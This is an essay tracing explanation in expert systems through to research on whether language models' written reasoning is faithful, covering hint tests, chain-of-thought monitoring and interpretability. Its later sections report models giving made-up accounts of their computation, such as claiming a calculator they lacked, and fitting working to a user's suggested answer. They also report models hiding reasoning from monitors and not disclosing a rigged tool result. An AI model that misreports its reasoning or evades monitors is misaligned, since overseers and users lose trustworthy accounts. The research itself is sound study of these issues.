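Much of this depends on what the system knows about the user. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, doubted that it could learn much, since a typical session gives few clues about a person's knowledge and aims. The project dealt with this partly by treating its model of the user as incomplete, recording any assumptions and relying on follow-up questions to correct them. Gilbert also noticed that people constantly explain things to each other but seldom ask computers for explanations, even in experiments where a human was secretly playing the computer. They may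 not expect a useful answer, or may find the situation too strange for an ordinary conversation. The SETQ dialogue shows that a system could give better answers, but it doesn't test whether people would ask for them or make better decisions afterwards.

### Fidelity first

In *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, Moore and Paris (1991) set out nine requirements, based on studies of how people explain things and on their own experience building these systems.

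- **Fidelity:** The explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning.
- **Knowledge from multiple sources:** The system needs definitions, facts, problem-solving methods and a record of the case.
- **Naturalness:** Explanations should follow the patterns people use, and a whole conversation should hang together.
- **Responsiveness:** The system must answer follow-up questions and offer another explanation if the first one fails.
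- **Flexibility:** It needs several ways of answering the same question.
- **Sensitivity:** It should take account of the user's knowledge and goals, the problem and the conversation so far.
- **Extensibility:** Developers must be able to add new types of question and new strategies easily.
- **Portability:** The general strategies should work in other fields, with room for developers to add special ones.
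- **Adaptive capabilities:** The system should improve its strategies through experience with users.

Moore and Paris put fidelity first because, in their view, users can't trust an explanation without it. For the same reason, they ruled out text that a programmer had written in advance. Suppose a programmer attaches a note to the digitalis program saying that it reduces the dose when calcium is above 10. A colleague later raises the threshold to 11 and forgets to update the note. The explanation is now false, and the physician has no way of telling. Moore and Paris therefore required the system to compose its text from the same knowledge it used to solve the problem. Swartout had made the same objection to prewritten text, and added that programmers of a large system would have to predict every question users might ask, which is close to impossible.

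Paris goes further and describes explanations made this way as "always guaranteed to be accurate". That is true only in a limited sense. If the developer puts a false arrow in the domain model, the program will give bad advice and accurately cite the false arrow as its reason. The guarantee also fails if someone simplifies the text too much. Swartout considered letting XPLAIN tell the kind of "white lies" teachers use. An earlier version of the digitalis program reduced the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold, and a later version used a sliding reduction. The fixed reduction is easier to understand, so XPLAIN could have presented it first and corrected it afterwards. This would probably help a student, but a physician who stopped reading before the correction could be wrong about her patient's dose.

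### Extra work for somebody else's benefit

Few developers adopted the approach. In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998), Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues write that developers had not been "too quick or too eager" to adopt frameworks like Explainable Expert Systems. They mention a popular textbook on expert systems that stresses the importance of explanation twice in its introduction but not again in the remaining 600 pages. A developer had to supply abstract knowledge from which the system would derive the rules. To the developer, this was a lot of work that the program didn't need, since writing the rules directly would produce the same advice. Barzilay and her colleagues also thought it was difficult for one person to be an expert both in the field and in communicating about it.

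This is their own assessment, made without a survey of developers, but it fits the project's record. Paris lists only "demonstration-size" systems: the Lisp adviser, a prototype for diagnosing computer networks and another for cardiologists in intensive care.

The extra work had other benefits. Separate facts and principles are easier to update than hundreds of tangled rules, and Swartout found the myxedema mistake because he had to spell out the reasons. He also came to think that explaining a program from a real understanding of it requires nearly all the knowledge needed to write it, so an easier method was unlikely. But the extra work came at the start, and many of the benefits went to users or to whoever maintained the program years later.

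Barzilay and her colleagues proposed dividing the work between the domain expert, who writes the reasoning rules as usual, and a "communication engineer", who designs a second, simpler model for explanations. The expert system fills in this second model as it runs. In their example program, which recommends computer security measures, a rule about preventing damage links five things, including the defence, its location and whatever might defeat it. The model for explanations links only the defence and the damage, which is closer to how people talk about security. This leaves the domain expert with less to do. But if someone changes a rule without checking the second model, the explanations can stop matching the reasoning, which is a milder form of the problem with text written in advance.

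### When nobody has supplied the reasons

XPLAIN could justify a rule because a person had supplied the reasons before the rule existed. Nobody supplies reasons in advance for what a neural network learns. Its developers choose the data, the network's design and what training will reward, and they can log every adjustment made during training. Suppose they train a network on heart patients' records, and it learns to recommend less digitalis for patients with low potassium. The log would show that certain adjustments brought its doses closer to those in the records, but it would contain nothing about automaticity. The network might not even be using potassium. Diuretics can lower potassium, so it could have learned to recommend less digitalis for patients who take diuretics.

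Swartout considered whether an analyser could work backwards from a finished program to the principles behind it, which would make it possible to explain programs that nobody had designed with explanation in mind. He expected the analyser to need about as much knowledge as XPLAIN and to run into ambiguity, because several sets of reasons can lead to the same code. For example, an instruction to multiply the dose by 0.67 for patients with myxedema would make sense if the disease made them more sensitive to the drug, or if it made the drug build up. An analyser with only the code could choose either reason and write a convincing explanation. A network is harder still to analyse, because its learned numbers lack even the descriptive names, like "factor of reduction", that variables in the old digitalis program had.

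Language models now do well on much of the rest of the list. If a user types "Huh?", a model can rephrase its answer or give an example, in almost any field, without programmers writing strategies for it. It can also consider earlier questions and adjust its explanation for a beginner or a specialist. Moore and her colleagues needed a library of strategies and a saved plan to do a small part of this for one kind of Lisp program.

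None of this provides fidelity. The Lisp adviser explained SETF from the same definition that the program writer had used to choose it. But a language model that has learned from many texts about digitalis could write XPLAIN's paragraph about potassium and automaticity to accompany any low dose it recommended, whether or not potassium had affected the recommendation. The paragraph would describe the heart correctly but could still misstate why the model recommended the dose. The paragraph is like the programmer's outdated note about calcium in this respect, except that the model can also answer follow-up questions about it.

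Developers write down some of their reasons, for instance in documents about how a model should behave, and a model can quote these. But such documents record what the developers wanted, and training may have produced something slightly different. Training lacks the recorded steps by which XPLAIN's Writer derived each instruction from a principle.

The approach might be more useful for programs that language models write. A language model could draft a domain model and principles in far less time than a developer, removing much of the work that put developers off. A conventional program like the Writer could then derive the adviser from them and keep the record. The adviser's explanations would be as faithful as XPLAIN's, however the language model produced the draft, and a cardiologist could check the arrows one at a time. This would work only for knowledge that can be expressed as arrows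 and principles, and only if the cardiologist knew enough to spot mistakes.

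## Is an explanation written after the fact worth having?

Swartout and his colleagues wanted a system to explain its advice using the same knowledge that had produced it. Other researchers dropped that requirement for ordinary users. They reserved the trace of the system's reasoning for engineers and used a separate process to construct reasons for accepting an answer after the system had reached it. Explanations produced this way are called reconstructive.

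Reconstructive explanation depends on a distinction that Paris, Wick and Thompson drew in 1988. A system's line of reasoning is the steps it takes to reach a conclusion, and its line of explanation is the steps it shows the user to support that conclusion. In MYCIN, the line of explanation was an edited copy of the line of reasoning. A reconstructive system builds its line of explanation separately, so the two can differ, and the user may have no way of noticing.

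### Why separate the two lines?

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that existing explanation facilities offered little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than its users. Many of those steps, such as the age check in MYCIN's rule about alcoholism, don't help a physician judge whether the advice is sound.

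Another argument came from how people explain things. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, cites Ericsson and Simon to argue that experts don't remember many details of how they solved a problem. When asked for reasons, they combine what they remember with related knowledge, such as what textbooks say. Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, add that people skip steps and sometimes use arguments that played no part in finding the solution. Wick suggests that this freedom may be one reason human explanations are so good.

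Explanations written after the fact may be clear and convincing, but that matters less if the listener wants to find out what the expert did. Suppose a surveyor glances at a stained wall and blames the gutter because the house next door had the same trouble last year. Ten minutes later, she explains her diagnosis by talking about rain and the position of the stain. Everything she says about the wall may be true, but the householder still won't learn that she never really considered another cause. Similarly, when Clancey's physicians justified their rules, they could have been right about the medicine but wrong about their own reasoning.

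*Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving* (Chandrasekaran, 1990) describes two ways a system can produce an explanation. One is "introspecting", which means examining the record of its own problem-solving or the knowledge it used. The other is "concocting", which means composing a justification that makes the decision plausible, regardless of how the system reached it. A system has to concoct if it has no record, or if users couldn't understand the record or don't need it. Chandrasekaran compares the result to a mathematical proof, which can persuade readers without retracing how the mathematician arrived at the theorem.

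This comparison makes concocted explanations look better than they are. A reader can safely ignore how a mathematician found a proof, because if the proof is valid and the axioms are consistent, nobody can produce a valid proof of the opposite. But advice about walls or patients depends on rules with exceptions, so there can be a good case for one answer and a better case for another. A reader who sees only the good case may be badly misled. Chandrasekaran's own group at Ohio State University concentrated on introspection.

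### How REX built an explanation

Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX (Reconstructive Explainer), left the expert system unchanged. According to Lacave and Díez, the expert system supplied a set of clues about its reasoning, and a filter selected which ones to pass on. The explainer then searched its own knowledge for concepts that would justify those clues, and another module turned the result into English. Barzilay and colleagues add that the explainer's knowledge was mainly about causes and was completely separate from the expert system's. The search had to find a path through this knowledge from the data of the case to the conclusion the expert system had already reached.

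The damp-wall program, for example, concluded with a factor of 0.72 that the gutter was leaking. Its clues would include the rules it applied and the householder's answers about the rain, the dry air and the position of the stain. Suppose the filter passes on the rain, the position of the stain and the conclusion. The explainer's own knowledge links a leaking gutter to water running down the wall after rain, and that water to brickwork getting wet from the top. The explainer finds this path and prints it. This gives the householder a better account than WHY or HOW could have, since none of the four rules mentions water running down a wall.

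But the story no longer includes the dry air, which was the condition of Rule 4. Without that rule, the factor for a leaking gutter would have been 0.54. A householder who knew that the air was dry only because the heating had been on all week would have no reason to mention the heating.

*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) reports that REX allowed different degrees of coupling between the solver's trace and the explanation, to suit different audiences. With very loose coupling, the damp-wall explainer would receive only the householder's answers and the conclusion, and could connect them in any way its knowledge allowed. With tighter coupling, its path would also have to include the program's intermediate finding that water was entering from outside. If it had to account for every rule, the dry air would reappear in the explanation, which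 would be nearly a trace again. The degree of coupling therefore greatly affects what the householder can learn about the program from the text, but the text might read just as smoothly at any setting.

Barzilay and her colleagues objected on practical grounds that an explainer has to do much the same reasoning as the expert system to find a causal chain, so developers have to duplicate that work. They wanted to spare whoever built the explanations this effort. But the duplication can be useful, because if the explainer can't find its own path to the conclusion, the conclusion may be unsupported. Merely translating the system's trace would never reveal this.

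### The 1993 workshop

Researchers argued heatedly at workshops in 1988 and 1990 about whether explanation was a task in its own right, on a level with solving the problem. By 1993, when specialists met at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, most of them agreed that it was. Wick, who summarised the discussion, calls this conclusion "revolutionary" and lists the growing acceptance of reconstructive explanation as another main trend.

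The participants also concluded that, in trace-based explanation, the solver's method was mainly useful for answering comparative questions, such as "what if?" and "why not?". They thought that, for some classes of user, reconstructive techniques could answer these without access to the method. This is true if the user wants to know why the alternative is worse, but less so if the user wants to know whether the program considered it. When a householder asks why the wall's problem isn't a burst pipe, a reconstructive explainer might answer that a burst pipe would keep the stain growing in dry weather. That is helpful, but the householder wouldn't learn from it that the program has no rules about pipes and would have blamed the gutter even if a pipe had burst.

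Wick also wanted explanation to help with the reasoning. Most people have described a problem to somebody and suddenly seen what they had missed, and a reconstructive explainer might do something similar for an expert system. If the system had learned some of its rules from experience, trying to justify them might reveal exceptions that the learning process had overlooked. This seems the most promising of his suggestions, because the explainer would be checking the system's rules for flaws.

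He also suggested that a system could become much more confident in a hypothesis if several problem-solving methods supported it. That depends on how different the methods are. Suppose the damp-wall explainer used the same answers and surveyor's knowledge, and also arrived at 0.72 for the gutter. MYCIN's formula for combining two supporting factors would raise the total to 0.72 + 0.72 × (1 − 0.72), or about 0.92, even though the second result added no new information about the wall.

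### A question about cutting speed

Kühn and Birk's own system, RIETO, didn't use the solver's trace. They built it at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence to explain plans for making metal parts on a lathe, a machine that spins a workpiece against a cutting tool. A plan gives the sequence of cuts and, for each cut, the tool, speed, depth and feed, which is how far the tool advances with each rotation. RIETO could explain a plan whether a program, an expert or the user had made it. Users could ask "Why?", "Why not?", "Source?" and "Info?", but not "How?".

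RIETO's knowledge came from textbooks, old plans and experts. The developers took typical plans from a filing cabinet and asked an expert to explain them, using passages from a textbook and his own experience. They wrote many of the results as formal rules, but kept each rule linked to its original wording, its source and the reason for it, where they had one. For example, one rule for rough cuts in cast iron is linked to the remark "otherwise high tool wear". A user might want that remark even though a solver can apply the rule without it.

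Kühn and Birk took their definition of an explanation from the philosophy of science. An explanation of a fact E consists of a set T of general statements and a set A of particular facts that together imply E. The explanation must not contain E itself or anything unnecessary. In RIETO's answers, T is a single rule and A is the set of facts that satisfy the rule's conditions.

This case combines the paper's scattered examples about cutting speed. Suppose a plan calls for a rough cut in a workpiece of GGG80, a German grade of cast iron, at a speed of 500 metres per minute and a feed of 0.45 millimetres per rotation. The user selects the speed and clicks "Why?". RIETO uses four criteria to choose its answer.

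**Question pertinence.** RIETO collects every rule or recommendation with a conclusion about cutting speed, whatever speed it favours. In this case, one recommends a speed below 600 for cast iron, and the other recommends a speed below 800 and a feed below 0.8 for rough cuts in cast iron. RIETO leaves out a recommendation about which tool material to use for alloyed steel because it does not concern cutting speed.

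**Problem adequacy.** RIETO checks that the rule applies to this job by trying to prove the rule's conditions from the problem description. Here it has to establish that GGG80 is a kind of cast iron. It would discard any speed limits for steel at this point.

**Solution consistency** requires the plan to satisfy all of a rule's conclusions. The speed of 500 is within both limits and the feed of 0.45 is below 0.8, so both rules pass. If the feed had been 0.9, RIETO would have rejected the rough-cut rule, even though the user had asked only about speed. Kühn and Birk included this check so that RIETO would not justify one part of a plan with a rule that another part breaks.

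RIETO prefers the more specific rule, meaning the one that fits the case most closely. The rough-cut rule has closer conditions because it specifies both the kind of cut and the material, but the other rule has a closer conclusion because its range, below 600, lies inside the rough-cut rule's range, below 800. Kühn and Birk measure both kinds of closeness but don't specify which takes priority. If RIETO can't rank one rule above the other, it displays the first one it found and tells the user that more supporting arguments are available.

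The answer is in the original source's wording. If the answer is the rough-cut rule, the user can ask why it holds and learn about tool wear, or ask for its source and get a textbook title or an expert's name.

If the plan had called for 900 metres per minute, both rules would still be pertinent and applicable, but the plan would violate them. RIETO would then tell the user that it could not justify the speed, and list the two rules that pointed to a different one. If it had found no applicable rule about speed, it would report that it had no explanation. It is useful that RIETO distinguished these two cases. A trace would have shown why the solver chose 900.

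### Does it deceive the user?

Kühn and Birk raised the obvious objection themselves. If the explanation uses different knowledge from the solver, what good is it, when nothing guarantees that the solver applied this knowledge to the problem or will apply it to similar ones? They accepted the objection for developers, who need a trace to verify that the system is using its knowledge correctly. For end users, they thought it mattered more to get an honest assessment of the solution's quality. Their argument compares three solutions to the same problem:

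- The best solution is the one that works best in practice.
- The solver's solution is the one the expert system proposes.
- The explainer's solution is the one for which the explanation tool gives the most convincing arguments.

Ideally, the solver's solution, the explainer's solution and the best solution would all be the same. Either tool misleads users if its solution is far from the best one. Kühn and Birk held that this distance matters more to users than the distance between the solver's solution and the explainer's. They also expected the explainer's solution to be better than the solver's. RIETO, the explainer, looks at one setting at a time and can use everything in the knowledge base that bears on it, while the solver probably had to ignore some relevant knowledge to find any solution at all. A trace, however, is always biased towards the solver.

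An explanation written after the fact can be worth having. A machinist making a part probably cares more about getting the right speed than about how the program works. If the solver overlooked a rule about cast iron and the explainer finds it, the machinist is better off with the explainer.

However, the argument works only if the explainer can contradict the plan, and RIETO's ability to do so is limited. Suppose a plan has a speed of 700 and the same feed of 0.45. It violates the cast-iron rule, because 700 is above 600, but satisfies the rough-cut rule. When the user asks "Why?", the solution consistency criterion removes the cast-iron rule, and RIETO answers with the rough-cut rule alone. Kühn and Birk acknowledge that this criterion introduces a bias in favour of the given solution. RIETO's answer to "Why?" therefore criticises a plan only if the plan violates every applicable rule.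 A larger knowledge base is more likely to contain a rule that supports a bad plan.

The user can find the missing rule by asking another question. "Info?" lists all the applicable rules about cutting speed, for and against. "Why not 500?" makes RIETO test both speeds, which would show that the rough-cut rule allows either while the cast-iron rule allows only 500. If every applicable rule favours the user's alternative and none favours the plan, RIETO tells the user that the alternative is better. These answers are much fairer than the answer to "Why?", but the user has to be suspicious enough to ask for them, and to ask "Why not?" the user also needs a particular speed in mind.

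Critiquing systems, to which Kühn and Birk compare RIETO, have less of this problem because they are designed to criticise. Southwick describes one called ATTENDING, which reviewed anaesthetists' plans. It discussed each plan's good points, then its possible problems and the alternatives, and did not have to justify an answer of its own. RIETO could work in much the same way if it applied its "Why not?" procedure to a range of speeds without waiting for the user to suggest one.

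The explainer also needs reliable knowledge. Kühn and Birk describe RIETO as offering an independent verification of the plan, but it shares a knowledge base with the solver and is independent only in how it uses that knowledge. If the solver missed a rule, RIETO may find it. But if someone entered an upper limit as 600 when the textbook gave 400, both programs will accept 500, and the explanation will cite the textbook. Looking at one setting at a time can also mislead, because a speed that looks best by itself may not be best for the whole plan. For example, a faster cut saves production time but may wear out the tool.

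Even with a better explainer, users still can't see the distances that are supposed to matter to them. If they knew how far the plan was from the best solution, they wouldn't need the explanation. They can see whether the explainer agrees with the solver, but Kühn and Birk considered that comparison less important. Disagreement is a useful warning, because at least one of the two must be short of the best solution. Agreement is harder to interpret, particularly when both use the same knowledge. A machinist can eventually check the answer by looking at the worn tool at the end of a shift, but the minister with the forty-year pension plan has no similar evidence to examine.

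Kühn and Birk's reply also deals with only one problem at a time, although the objection covered similar future problems. People use explanations to form expectations. A machinist who reads that the speed is low to protect the tool will expect the system to choose a low speed for the next hard material too. If the solver had actually copied the speed from an old plan, it might do something different. The explanation would then have misled the machinist about the system, even though it was right about the metal.

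### Swapping in simpler reasoning

Wick went further, suggesting that if the system's strategy was too complicated for users to understand, the explainer could explain the solution using a more understandable one instead. He thought this would also help engineers, who might have less need to consider whether end users could follow the reasoning they were designing.

XPLAIN's proposed "white lies" were milder than the explanations Wick's explainer could give, since they would only have simplified a step the program took, while Wick's explainer could present a different strategy from the one the program used.

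An explanation that substitutes different reasoning for the system's own is harmless, and may be better, if that reasoning is good enough to reach the answer. Someone who finds a sum by a laborious method can reasonably show a friend a shortcut, and the friend can check it. But developers usually choose a complicated strategy because a simple one gets some cases wrong. The simple version makes a fair explanation in the easy cases, where the two agree. In the hard cases, the complicated strategy gets its answer from something the simple one misses, so a simple explanation has to leave that out.

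Suppose a lathe planner calculates speeds from a detailed model of heat, wear and cost, and the explainer justifies the plan with a rule that cast iron should be cut below 600. The machinist knows that this limit is out of date for a new type of cutting tool and rejects the plan. But the planner's calculation had already accounted for the new tool and produced 500 for another reason, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Alternatively, the model might contain an error about the new tool that the machinist would have spotted immediately if the explanation had mentioned the tool. In both cases the explanation fails Southwick's standard, which is that an explanation should equip users to act on a conclusion or refute it.

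Developers could at least label the substitute, so that users know they are reading a simpler argument for the same answer. They could also run the simple approach on many past cases and report how often it disagreed with the real one. A machinist would have less reason to trust the explanation if the two disagreed in one case out of three than if they almost never did. Wick's paper discusses neither precaution, though it acknowledges that serious questions remained open.

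Saving engineers' effort also has a drawback. When explanations came from the trace, a design nobody could follow made the explanations just as hard to follow, and users complained. With a separate explainer, users would be content, so engineers would learn about the design problem later, if at all.

### What the explanation is evidence of

A reconstructive explanation is evidence that someone can support the answer from a given body of knowledge, not evidence of how the system reached it. RIETO, for example, would give the same explanation for the same cut whether a program had calculated the speed, an expert had chosen it or an apprentice had guessed it. The same distinction applies when a language model gives reasons for its own answer.

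An explanation can support a value strongly or weakly. According to Kühn and Birk, a RIETO explanation implies the value that the user asked about, but their cutting-speed rules don't do this. The workpiece is cast iron, and cast iron should be cut below 600, so the speed should be below 600. This shows that 500 is allowed, but not that the speed should be 500. Under these two rules, RIETO would produce the same explanation for a speed of 20, although the cut would take 25 times as long as at 500.

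How much an explanation should persuade someone therefore depends on how many other answers the explainer could have justified. If it can justify almost any speed, its support for 500 is very weak evidence. If its rules are sound and it can justify almost no speeds except those close to 500, its explanation gives the machinist some reason to trust that speed. A trace, by contrast, can show that the solver used the cast-iron rule, which an engineer may need to know, but not whether the rule was any good.

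RIETO can explain anybody's plan, so it is fairly easy to test. A workshop could submit some old plans that had ruined tools or wasted a day, along with some good ones, and click "Why?" for each. If RIETO justified the bad speeds as readily as the good ones, the machinists would know to give its explanations little weight.

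## Do today's models report how they reached their answers?

An engineer who doubted one of MYCIN's explanations could compare it with the rules the program had applied. A language model leaves no such record, so researchers have to test by experiment whether its written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They can change something in the question and see whether the reasoning mentions the change, alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or compare the written reasoning with the model's internal activity.

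Some people who rely on explanations don't test whether they are faithful. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods for explaining AI models. Eight had either not tested for faithfulness or had assumed it, and 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. A tester asks the question again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is C, and the model answers C. The remark is the only difference between the two prompts, so it probably caused the switch. If the chain of thought before the second answer gives several plausible reasons for C but never mentions the professor, it has left out what probably changed the model's answer.

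Turpin and colleagues used a subtler hint in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They put worked examples before each question and ordered the options so that the right answer to every example was A. The models then chose A more often, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

Developers had not yet trained those models to reason at length before answering. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested models that had this training. They compared each model's answers with and without a hint, then counted how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint when the model had used it. The rates were low, often under 20 per cent. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites them as evidence that models may not use the reasoning they write.

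Newer figures are higher. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a hint test on 12 open-weight models. A hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them, or 69.7 per cent. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted a model's rate better than model size did.

The results of the two studies depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged, so it would be a mistake to treat them as measurements of progress. The figures above come from Sonnet, a language model that judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. A second method, which judged the same reasoning in two stages, gave an average acknowledgment rate of 82.6 per cent and reversed some comparisons. With Sonnet as the judge, the larger of two OLMo models acknowledged hints in 81.0 per cent of cases and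 the smaller in 56.9 per cent. The second method gave 71.9 per cent for the larger and 80.2 per cent for the smaller.

Some disagreement between judges over what counts as disclosure is understandable. A chain of thought might mention that the professor favours C, include a plan to check this independently, and then give other grounds for C. One judge could count that as disclosure because the hint appears in the text, while another could object that the text presents the answer as independent of the hint.

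The test has other weaknesses. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so it would sometimes have switched to C without the hint, and then its silence about the professor would be accurate. More importantly, the test can only detect influences that somebody thought to plant. A model that disclosed every hint about professors might still be responding to something else in the question, such as its length or the order of the options.

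### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Another approach is to edit the model's written reasoning. Suppose a model works through the damp-wall rules and writes that the factor for water from outside is 0.8. Without any edit, it multiplies this by 0.9 and gets 0.72 for a leaking gutter. The tester changes 0.8 to 0.5 and lets the model continue from there. If it now gets 0.45, it was using the written figure. If it still gets 0.72, it reached the answer some other way.

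*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes several experiments of this kind. In one, researchers corrupted steps at different points in the reasoning and measured how far the model's preference for its answer shifted. Steps beyond a point 70 to 85 per cent of the way through had no influence. People also add a few lines of confirmation after finishing a calculation, so this alone is not very worrying. Esakkiraja and colleagues (2026) found models that decided on an answer before writing any reasoning, which is more worrying because all the reasoning they then write is a justification for that answer.

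Deleting a written step doesn't remove the information behind it from the model, so the answer may still depend on that information even if it doesn't depend on the text. Tutek and colleagues (2025) therefore altered the model's stored numbers to make it unlearn a single step. If the answer then changes, it probably depended on that information, whether or not the model used the written step.

Editing a line can reveal whether it affects the answer, but not where it came from. Researchers have to look inside the model to find that out.

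### How a model added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the researchers' employer, Anthropic, had released in October 2024. A model's neurons are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore built a substitute that imitates the model using 30 million simpler units, called features. Many features respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers could then trace how features affected one another on the way to an answer and diagram the result.

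They asked the model for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. The diagram shows two main routes to that answer, which the model followed at the same time:

- **Rough size:** Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit:** Features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The model had memorised the addition table for single digits, as many people do.

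Neither route is enough by itself, but 95 is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9, which is the method children learn at school. Nothing in the diagram resembles this method. When the researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before.

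They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two abilities differently. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whose writers presumably did carry the 1. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal computation produced right answers. Neither process required the explanation to match how the model adds.

The model's account is a reconstructive explanation, since the model composed it from general knowledge of arithmetic after reaching the answer. It is a good one by Wick's standards, because it supports the answer and is far easier to follow than the two routes. But Wick and Thompson built their explainer as a separate program and knew that its output was not a record. Here the user asked what the model had done, and the model replied with a first-person report in the past tense.

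This does little harm for such a small sum, because anyone can check the answer. But it could mislead someone who wanted to know what else the model can do. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so a reader who believed the account would expect the model to add twelve-digit numbers just as reliably, which a rough estimate and a memorised table don't guarantee.

A chain of thought is more likely than a later explanation to show how the model reached its answer, because the model writes it before answering. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples of chains of thought with the model's internal activity. In one example, the model needed the square root of 0.64. A diagram of its activity shows that it found this from the square root of 64, so the chain of thought was faithful in this case.

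The other two required the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none. The researchers found no sign that it had actually calculated its answer.

In the last example, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The final step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The diagram shows the model dividing 4 by 5 and writing 0.8 as the cosine. (The true value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians and 0.921 if it is in degrees.) When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's working changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, the model got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

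The 0.8 might well pass an editing test. If a tester changed it to 0.6, the model could multiply by 5 and answer 3, which would suggest that the written figure mattered. It did affect what came next, but the model had chosen it to fit the answer.

These examples show that such things happen, but not how often. The researchers got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose which cases to publish. Because the diagrams describe the substitute rather than the original model, the researchers also tested them by altering features in the original. In one prompt, a feature for 6 + 9 helped the model complete a date as 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model completed the date as 1998.

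### When the writing does the work

A defender of written reasoning could reply that 36 + 59 is too easy to be a fair test. A typical language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can take before it produces the next piece of text. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Similarly, when someone multiplies two twenty-digit numbers on paper, the partial products are part of the calculation, and a mistake in one will usually make the answer wrong.

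Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when models "think" in human language, overseers have a chance to read that reasoning and watch for an intention to misbehave. They expected this method to miss some misbehaviour and warned that the opportunity might not last.

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then measured how much an overseer could learn this way. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, they built tests of monitorability, roughly how well someone can detect important things about a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought made models easier to monitor. Monitors that saw only a model's actions and final output did far worse than those that read the chain of thought.

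These results are compatible with the low disclosure rates in hint tests. Following a hint takes almost no computation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. The argument from difficulty applies only to work that is too long to do silently. That includes most of a hard proof, but not a decision to skip one of its cases. Models don't have to write such decisions down, but they often do, which helps explain why monitors do so well.

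Models can also do a growing amount of work silently. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor: solving problems with no chain of thought, and controlling what the chain of thought contains. It found that the first improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers work to lower it because better prediction generally makes a model more capable. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved silent reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

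draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and silent reasoning, and wants all the leading companies to publish their figures. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives two recent examples. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

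According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model, OpenAI attributes Astra's decline to its greater capabilities, not to its architecture or any direct pressure on its written reasoning. If that is right, OpenAI has no single mistake to undo, but training may still be a partial remedy. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their output, which improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less informative. However, text can predict an answer very well without describing how the model reached it.

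OpenAI rightly calls its two measures imperfect. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, so testing that ability doesn't show how the model works when it is free to write. But the case for trusting written reasoning on hard problems was that models could not solve them without it. Some problems will probably always be too long to solve without writing, so models will have to do part of the computation in text. With each generation of models, though, those problems are likely to be harder, and the overseer is less likely to be able to follow the text.

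### Translating internal activity into text

If a model writes out less of its reasoning, overseers can look for it inside the model. Feature diagrams take skill to read and often fail. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried translating a model's internal activity into ordinary English in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

The method works on activations, which are long lists of numbers that each represent the model's state at one layer and one point in the text. One language model, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. A second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and teaches the reconstructor to reproduce activations more accurately from those descriptions.

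The researchers scored the pair with the formula 1 − E/V, where E is the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction, and V is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean of all activations. A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions captured most of the variation but missed 20 to 40 percent of it.

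Testers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They gave the model a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had secretly rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, although its instructions were to report results accurately. A user who couldn't see the tool's output would have assumed the figure came from the tool.

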